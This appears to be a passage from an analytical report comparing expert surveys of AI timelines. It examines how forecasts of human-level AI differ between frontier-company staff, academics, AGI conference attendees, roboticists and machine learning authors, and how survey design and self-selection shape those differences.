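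That correction only works for groups that were invited to the survey. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 edition thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues from which the team draws its sample. Researchers who publish nothing at those venues aren't invited, so their views would be missing even if everyone invited responded.

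Adding these researchers would still have a limited effect on the headline forecast, because the aggregate weights everyone equally. Suppose they should make up 5% of the 2024 sample, none of them are in it now, and they all put an even chance of HLMI three years away. If the forecasts follow exponential curves, adding them would shorten the headline horizon from 18 years to about 16.7. The more important problem is that the surveys can't show what frontier researchers as a group expect.

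### Frontier companies and the rest of industry

"Industry" in these surveys covers anyone who publishes at the sampled venues and works for a company, whether that company trains frontier models or uses machine learning to detect card fraud. A frontier researcher's daily work may be more like that of a university group studying language models than that of a fraud-detection team.

Combining all companies can hide a very large difference at a few of them. Suppose that ten of the 58 or so non-academics in the 2019 regression worked at frontier companies and expected to wait one-sixth as long as everyone else, while the other 48 agreed with the academics. The average logged wait of non-academics would then be lower by

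(10/58) × ln 6 ≈ 0.31,

which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.36 between academics and everyone else. With a standard error of 0.177, the coefficient would have to be about 0.35 to be significant, so the regression would probably not have revealed even a sixfold difference.

The most direct comparison between frontier companies and universities comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The participants came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more skeptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

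This is some evidence of a real divide, though a sample of 25 people chosen for their prominence can't show how large it is among researchers in general. Explosive growth is also a separate question from when HLMI will arrive. Someone could expect HLMI in 2035 and still think that progress afterwards will be gradual.

The ESPAI surveys have separate questions about explosive growth and about when HLMI will arrive. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about the argument that AI systems that do nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. A researcher who doubts explosive growth could still give later dates for HLMI if they expect AI to reach human level mainly by speeding up its own development.

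### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A survey that recruits experts directly can include people who no longer publish. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) include computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, and members of the public. The institute surveys the panel every month and sometimes repeats a question to see how the same people's views have changed.

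As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, the eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
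- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists forecast whether and when more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would exist. They gave the probability of this agreement before 2100, and the year in which they expected it if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a forecast of 2047.

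Someone who gave exactly the median answers would therefore expect AGI to become more likely than not in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050. They would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065.

This is about 15 years later than the 2042 forecast for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition is weaker in most respects. It leaves out physical work and a tenth of the remaining tasks, and it allows machines to cost more than people. The panel may be more cautious than conference authors because it includes economists and policy researchers. The method could also contribute, since ESPAI averages probability curves, which gives people with short timelines more influence than LEAP's medians do. Panelists may also expect their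 colleagues to take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

Another LEAP question asked what share of panelists would say that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post on the panel's early findings, misread as only a 23% chance of the scenario itself. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose the scenario would also answer 23%, while seeing almost no chance that a majority would choose it. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since corrected the wording in its report.

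LEAP could provide the comparison by employer that the conference surveys lack. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the April–May results gives a single date for all experts, so it doesn't show whether company staff expect AGI earlier than academics or economists do. The groups are also small enough that only a large difference between them would be convincing. Both the first and eighth rounds were completed by 264 experts and superforecasters. Even if all of them were experts, split evenly between the four professions, each group would have only 66 people. If their views varied as much as those of the 2016 ESPAI respondents, two groups' horizons would have to differ by a factor of about 1.5.

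The panel's experts disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter forecast that AI-discovered drugs will make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter forecast 10%.

### Dates from company leaders

The leaders of frontier companies give much earlier dates than any of these groups. In December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger wrote that leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The table compares that range with the results of the two most recent surveys.

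| Group | Date | Event | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, December 2024 | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Average forecast reaches 50% |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 2050 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
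| Leaders of frontier companies, by December 2025 | 2026–2029 | "Human-level AI," with no shared definition | Range of individual predictions |

Measured from the end of 2025, the leaders' latest date is about four years away and the LEAP experts' date of 2050 is about 25 years away, at least six times as far. No regional difference in the conference surveys is nearly that large.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different things. A leader who predicts human-level AI by 2028 may have in mind a system that can do most office work, and may mean either that it is possible by then or that it is likely. The predictions also aren't a systematic sample, because journalists and bloggers quote executives who offer striking dates, and executives who decline to give a date aren't counted. A chief executive's prediction may also differ from what the company's researchers expect.

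Different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. LEAP's AGI definition leaves out physical work, yet the experts gave it only about a 20% overall chance by 2039, ten years after the latest date the leaders gave.

### Inside knowledge, self-selection and commercial interest

Three explanations seem most plausible for why people at frontier companies might expect human-level AI sooner. They may know more about coming models, they may have chosen to work there because they already expected human-level AI soon, or they may benefit from others believing that it is close.

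Inside knowledge can clearly matter over short periods. When LEAP's eighth round opened, the longest software tasks that an AI model could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours, according to METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase experts expected by December had already happened. Anthropic's staff could have known about the model beforehand and forecast accordingly.

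Seeing one model early, however, puts an insider only months ahead. Early access could change a long-range forecast much more if insiders also saw evidence that progress was speeding up. Participants in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried that AI would speed up research in this way, out of public view. If that happens, academics will know less and less about the most advanced systems.

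Self-selection could produce a large gap even if neither group knows more than the other. Someone who thinks human-level AI is five years away has a strong reason to work on it now, while someone who thinks it is 80 years away may prefer a university post. Suppose that researchers' expected waits for human-level AI vary as much as they did in 2016, and that the logarithms of those waits are normally distributed. Selection alone could then make the waits of people at frontier companies one-sixth as long as those of researchers in general only if halving a person's expected wait made them about 2.4 times as likely to join. An effect that strong is believable for a choice of career, but much less plausible for a decision to answer an email with a vague subject.

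If commercial interest explains the gap between industry and academic forecasts, the gap should appear mainly in public statements. Early dates can help a company attract investors and employees, so its leaders have reason to sound more confident in public than they would in an anonymous survey. Researchers with little public role should then give later dates than their chief executives. The interviews suggest that publicity is only part of the explanation, because the researchers from frontier companies were less skeptical of explosive growth than the academics even though they were not raising money. Still, people whose careers and shares depend on rapid progress may sincerely come to believe in it.

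Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's forecasts, and that company leaders expected much more than the median expert. All three explanations fit this pattern of higher expectations among people closer to the companies, so it doesn't show which is right. The superforecasters' answers fit less well with the idea that technical knowledge leads to early dates. They expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did, and expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. But neither group as a whole has access to unreleased models, so this is weak evidence about how such access would affect forecasts.

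Accuracy would be a better test, at least of inside knowledge. If company staff know more, their forecasts for the next year or two should be more accurate than those of equally optimistic academics. LEAP's questions about the end of 2026 will soon allow that comparison, if enough company staff answered them. Long-range forecasts can't help yet because experts have no track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

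LEAP could also follow panelists who change jobs. If self-selection explains the gap, researchers who join a frontier company would have given early dates before they joined and would change them little afterwards. If they learn something inside the company, their dates should change after they join. Commercial interest could change their dates too, but only learning would also make their short-range forecasts more accurate.

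## Subfields: machine learning, robotics and general AI

Machine learning researchers, roboticists and authors at general AI conferences seem to give similar dates for human-level AI. People who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) give earlier dates, perhaps only because those who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend. The evidence is weaker than for regional differences, since most of it comes from small surveys with different questions.

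### Four communities in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first was people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom do no technical work and many of whom doubt claims of easy progress. The second was people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, who think the field should return to its original aim of general intelligence. The other two were the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

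| Group | Replies (response rate) | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Mean of the 50% answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 | 166 years |
| AGI conferences | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 | 144 years |
| Greek association | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 | 200 years |
| 100 most-cited | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 | 110 years |

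The years in the third to fifth columns are medians. At 50%, the AGI group is eight to ten years earlier than the others, with a wait of 27 years compared with 35 to 37. Müller and Bostrom did not test whether this difference is statistically significant, but their figures allow a rough check. If the logarithms of the waits are normally distributed, the mean wait is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation on the log scale. The AGI group's mean wait was about 60 years, so

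σ ≈ √(2 × ln(60/27)) ≈ 1.26.

This is close to the 1.2 estimated from the 2016 survey. With that much disagreement inside each group, the AGI median and the median of the other 98 replies would have to differ by a factor of about 1.6 to be distinguishable from chance, but they differ by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4.

The identical medians of the Greek association and the most-cited authors are weak evidence too, because with fewer than 30 people in each group, even a real twofold difference could easily go undetected.

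The order of the groups also changes from column to column. The Greek researchers gave the earliest date for a 10% chance and the latest for a 90% chance. The most-cited authors' mean was a year earlier than the AGI group's, but respondents could enter any year up to 5000, and a single answer of 3000 would move the most-cited group's mean by about 30 years.

Respondents' use of round numbers also makes the medians unstable. The median for all 170 replies was 2040, the same as for the AGI group alone, although the other three groups had later medians. That could not happen if answers were spread smoothly over the years, so many respondents must have picked the same few dates. When answers cluster, a few people can move a small group's median by a decade.

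Respondents could also answer "never". Seven did so for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians without saying which groups they came from. If all seven came from the philosophy and theory conference, counting them would move that group's median from 2048 to around 2060. The gap between the theorists and the AGI group could therefore be larger than the reported medians show.

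The communities disagreed more clearly about what would happen after human-level AI. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point, while the other groups' medians were between 50% and 60%. In the AGI group, 46% thought that emulating a whole brain could contribute most to human-level AI, compared with none of the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the methods people favored and the dates they gave, which weakly suggests that research approach matters little for timelines.

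### Roboticists and other AI researchers in 2017

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used the same definition of human-level AI, a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. He suspected that the AGI researchers had made the earlier survey's overall date too early, and wanted to hear from more people working outside AGI. His AI experts had published at AAAI in 2015 or IJCAI in 2011, both general AI conferences. His roboticists were fellows of a professional robotics society or authors at the robotics conference ICRA in 2016. The non-experts had followed a link in a news article about a poker program that beat professional players.

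| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Roboticists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Roboticists gave later dates than the AI experts for a 50% and a 90% chance, but an earlier date for a 10% chance. The later dates may reflect caution from seeing how hard it is for machines to handle physical objects.

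The four-year gap between 2061 and 2065 also partly reflects the answer format. Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never," and Walsh calculated 2061 and 2065 by interpolating between 2050 and 2075. If a quarter of each group chose 2075, a four-year gap means that the share who chose 2050 or earlier was four percentage points lower among roboticists, or about four people out of 101. The sampling error in that comparison is around six points. Estimates later than 2100 are even less certain because they depend on what date "after 2100" stands for, which Walsh does not state.

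The roboticists' forecast wait is 1.09 times as long as the AI experts', with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.6 if opinions varied as much as in 2016. This interval rules out a gap as large as the one between Asia and North America in 2016, but not a moderate one.

Another question in the survey gave a similar result. Respondents judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. Roboticists chose 29.0 on average and AI experts 31.1, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.096). Non-experts chose 36.5, significantly more than either group.

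The non-experts expected to wait half as long for human-level AI as the AI experts did. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the non-experts had just read about a machine's victory and then volunteered for a survey about automation, so they may have been more impressed by AI than the general public.

Walsh notes that the overall date in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2040, is closer to his non-experts' date than to his experts'. This is partly because AGI researchers supplied 42% of the replies to Müller and Bostrom. The most-cited authors in that survey gave a date of 2050, which is still 11 years earlier than that of Walsh's AI experts. Four of those years reflect the time between the surveys, since the waits were 37 and 44 years. The other seven could be chance, as there were only 29 most-cited authors. Walsh also asked about human-level AI last, after the 70 occupations, which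 may have made his respondents more cautious, just as questions about particular jobs may have made the FAOL forecasts later.

### Machine learning authors beside Walsh's experts

Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey covered only researchers who published at machine learning conferences, so they used Walsh's results to check whether other experts' forecasts differed. They compared the dates his experts gave with their own respondents' date of 2057. They called the differences tiny compared with the gap between respondents in Asia and North America, and concluded that their findings about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would probably hold for experts outside machine learning.

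The figure of 2057 differs from the paper's headline forecast of an even chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Grace and colleagues do not explain how they obtained 2057. The headline comes from averaging all respondents' probability curves, whereas 2057 is probably the median of the years by which individual respondents gave a 50% chance, which would match how Walsh summarized his data. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis supports this, since their method also uses medians and gave 2058. With 2061, the machine learning authors' forecast would match that of Walsh's AI experts exactly.

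This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the surveys asked about different events. Grace and colleagues describe Walsh's question as almost identical to theirs, but he used Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition. Machine learning researchers who gave 2057 for the harder event should have given an earlier date for the easier one.

Adjusting for the question's framing also widens the gap. Walsh used only the fixed-probabilities framing, whereas half of the 2016 respondents received fixed years. The 2016 regression implies that if all of them had received Walsh's framing, their typical wait would have been about 35 years instead of 41. The AI experts' wait would then be about 1.3 times as long as the machine learning authors', and the roboticists' about 1.4 times. Correcting for the definition could make these ratios larger.

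### How much the definition matters

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at or above the level of a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI would reach the 90% threshold within 25 years and the 99% threshold within 50, so the stricter definition doubled the forecast time.

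If the same factor applied to the 2016 survey, the machine learning authors who responded would have expected Walsh's event in about 17 years. The wait Walsh's experts expected would then be more than two and a half times as long, a gap about as large as the one between regions.

The doubling probably exaggerates how much a definition affects the answers of people who see only one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about the percentages in ascending order, which invites people to space out their answers. Surveys that gave each person a single definition show hardly any effect. Under the same method of analysis, respondents forecast a wait of 42 years for the strict definition used in 2016 and about 41 years for the weaker definition Zhang and colleagues used in 2019. Views may have changed between the two surveys, but many respondents may also be answering for "human-level AI" and paying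 little attention to the exact wording.

So Grace and colleagues' comparison is consistent with either a small or a large difference between machine learning and the rest of AI. Which interpretation is right depends on how closely respondents read definitions, and the evidence on that conflicts.

Two older surveys of different groups produced very different forecasts. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that hosted many prominent AI researchers, 41% of participants thought that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never." Three years later, 21 participants at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for a machine that passes the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to seem human) and 2045 for one that does research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Because the surveys also asked different questions, it is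 impossible to tell how much of the contrast comes from the groups surveyed.

Coarse answer options can also create an apparent disagreement. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive. Walsh reports that 67.5% of the 80 who replied chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never." This looks far more skeptical than Müller and Bostrom's results, even though the median date from their most-cited authors, 2050, was also more than 25 years away in 2016 and referred to an easier milestone.

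### AGI conferences in 2018

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey also allows a direct comparison between communities, since everyone answered the same questions. Of the 164 people who completed it, 119 had attended ICML or IJCAI in Stockholm in July 2018. The other 45 had attended a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI) in Prague that August, which included the annual AGI conference and meetings on brain-inspired and neural-symbolic AI.

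The HLAI attendees gave earlier dates for all five scenarios in the survey, and the difference was statistically significant for each. Their answers were also less uncertain, with fewer years between the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance. The regression adjusts for gender, job role and continent of residence, so these do not explain the difference. Job role had no significant effect on the dates.

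If forecasts varied as much as in 2016, those from groups of 119 and 45 people would have to differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the difference to be statistically significant. The HLAI attendees therefore probably expected to wait at most about two-thirds as long as the others. This makes it more likely that the smaller gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey was also real. The five results are not independent, though, because the same people answered all the questions.

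### Two venues and six in 2023

The 2023 ESPAI is a better test of whether machine learning authors differ from other AI researchers, because everyone saw the same definition of HLMI. It added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML, including AAAI and IJCAI, the two general conferences from which Walsh had drawn his AI experts.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues found that NeurIPS and ICML authors answered much like the full sample. This was a somewhat lenient test, because those authors made up most of the sample. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues compare the 1,895 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the 1,375 who had not, and again describe their opinions as similar. The two groups' dates for full automation of labor differed by 6.3 years, only 7% of the overall wait of 93 years.

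The comparison could still hide a moderate difference between machine learning and general AI, since some researchers in the second group had published at ICLR or JMLR, which also specialize in machine learning. Suppose that half of the second group were machine learning researchers and the other half expected HLMI to take twice as long. Assuming exponential curves, the second group's date would then be about eight years later than the first's. It would be odd to call those dates similar when the whole sample's wait was 24 years. A twofold gap between the subfields is therefore unlikely, as is the larger gap that a strict reading of the definitions would imply for 2016 and 2017.

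A narrower comparison from 2019 had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues compared HLMI forecasts from 198 ICML authors and 108 NeurIPS authors, including ten who had published at both, and found no significant effect of conference on the predicted dates. This is unsurprising, since the two conferences attract similar researchers.

Venues are only a rough guide to what people work on. The 2023 survey also asked for respondents' main area of AI, but the preprint uses the answers only for questions about progress within each area. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their area had come during their time in it. Extrapolating from these estimates gives a median of 19 years for an area to reach that level. This is not a forecast of HLMI, and the papers combine all areas into a single figure. The 2024 edition's headline date also combines forecasts from authors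 in every area.

The anonymized 2023 responses would allow finer comparisons if they include answers to the area question. An area with 100 HLMI forecasts would differ significantly from the rest of the sample if its typical wait for HLMI were longer or shorter by a factor of about 1.3.

### Who joins an AGI community

People at AGI conferences may give earlier dates because they study general intelligence and know something that other researchers don't, or because of self-selection, which could also explain early dates at frontier companies. Walsh thinks the members of Müller and Bostrom's AGI group were predisposed to early dates.

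Even a weak tendency for people who forecast early dates to join the AGI community would be enough to produce the gap that Müller and Bostrom found. Under the same assumptions as in the calculation for those companies, a person who expects half the wait needs to be only about 15% more likely to join. A gap of 1.5, as in the 2018 survey, requires about 22%. Expectations probably influence what people choose to work on at least that much.

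Selection can also happen when people decide whether to answer a questionnaire. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the AGI attendees replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the AGI and philosophy conferences, so people there knew who was asking. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference and a famous critic of AI, refused: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If other skeptics also refused, the theorists' date of 2048 is too early to represent their community as a whole.

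Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 non-respondents from the philosophy and most-cited groups to answer, but only three did. The two from the most-cited group gave dates averaging 2025, which is 25 years before their group's median, while the one from the philosophy group gave a date later than that group's median. Three responses are too few to settle the question, particularly as the most determined skeptics would be the hardest to persuade to answer.

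Uneven enthusiasm for the survey is a less likely explanation in 2018. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected 120 email addresses at HLAI and 286 at ICML and IJCAI, and received 45 and 119 completed surveys respectively, which are completion rates of 38% and 42%. They report rates of 50.6% for HLAI and 37.5% for the other two conferences, which would suggest that HLAI attendees were keener, but those rates don't match their counts.

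### Comparisons that avoid both problems

Differing definitions are a problem only when the groups come from different surveys, and selection by expected date is strongest when a community exists to pursue general AI. Walsh's comparison of roboticists with AI experts and the 2023 survey's comparison of older with newer venues largely avoid both problems, and neither found a clear difference. The 2023 comparison is more precise, and the evidence on robotics comes only from Walsh's 101 replies.

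Neither comparison adjusts for where respondents studied, so the regional gap could hide a small difference between subfields or create one. In 2016, researchers educated outside Asia expected to wait about 1.8 times as long as those educated in Asia. If the share educated in Asia were 20 percentage points lower among roboticists than among Walsh's AI experts, that alone would make the roboticists' typical expected wait about 12% longer, compared with the actual difference of 9%.

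The finding that AGI conference attendees forecast earlier dates is also reliable, because every group answered the same questions in both surveys that found it. It affects how to interpret older surveys that included many such attendees. Without the AGI group, Müller and Bostrom's overall date would have been close to 2050 instead of 2040. But the gap is no reason to trust AGI researchers' dates more or less than anyone else's. If people who already expected early dates were somewhat more likely to become AGI researchers, that would produce the gap even if AGI researchers had no special insight.
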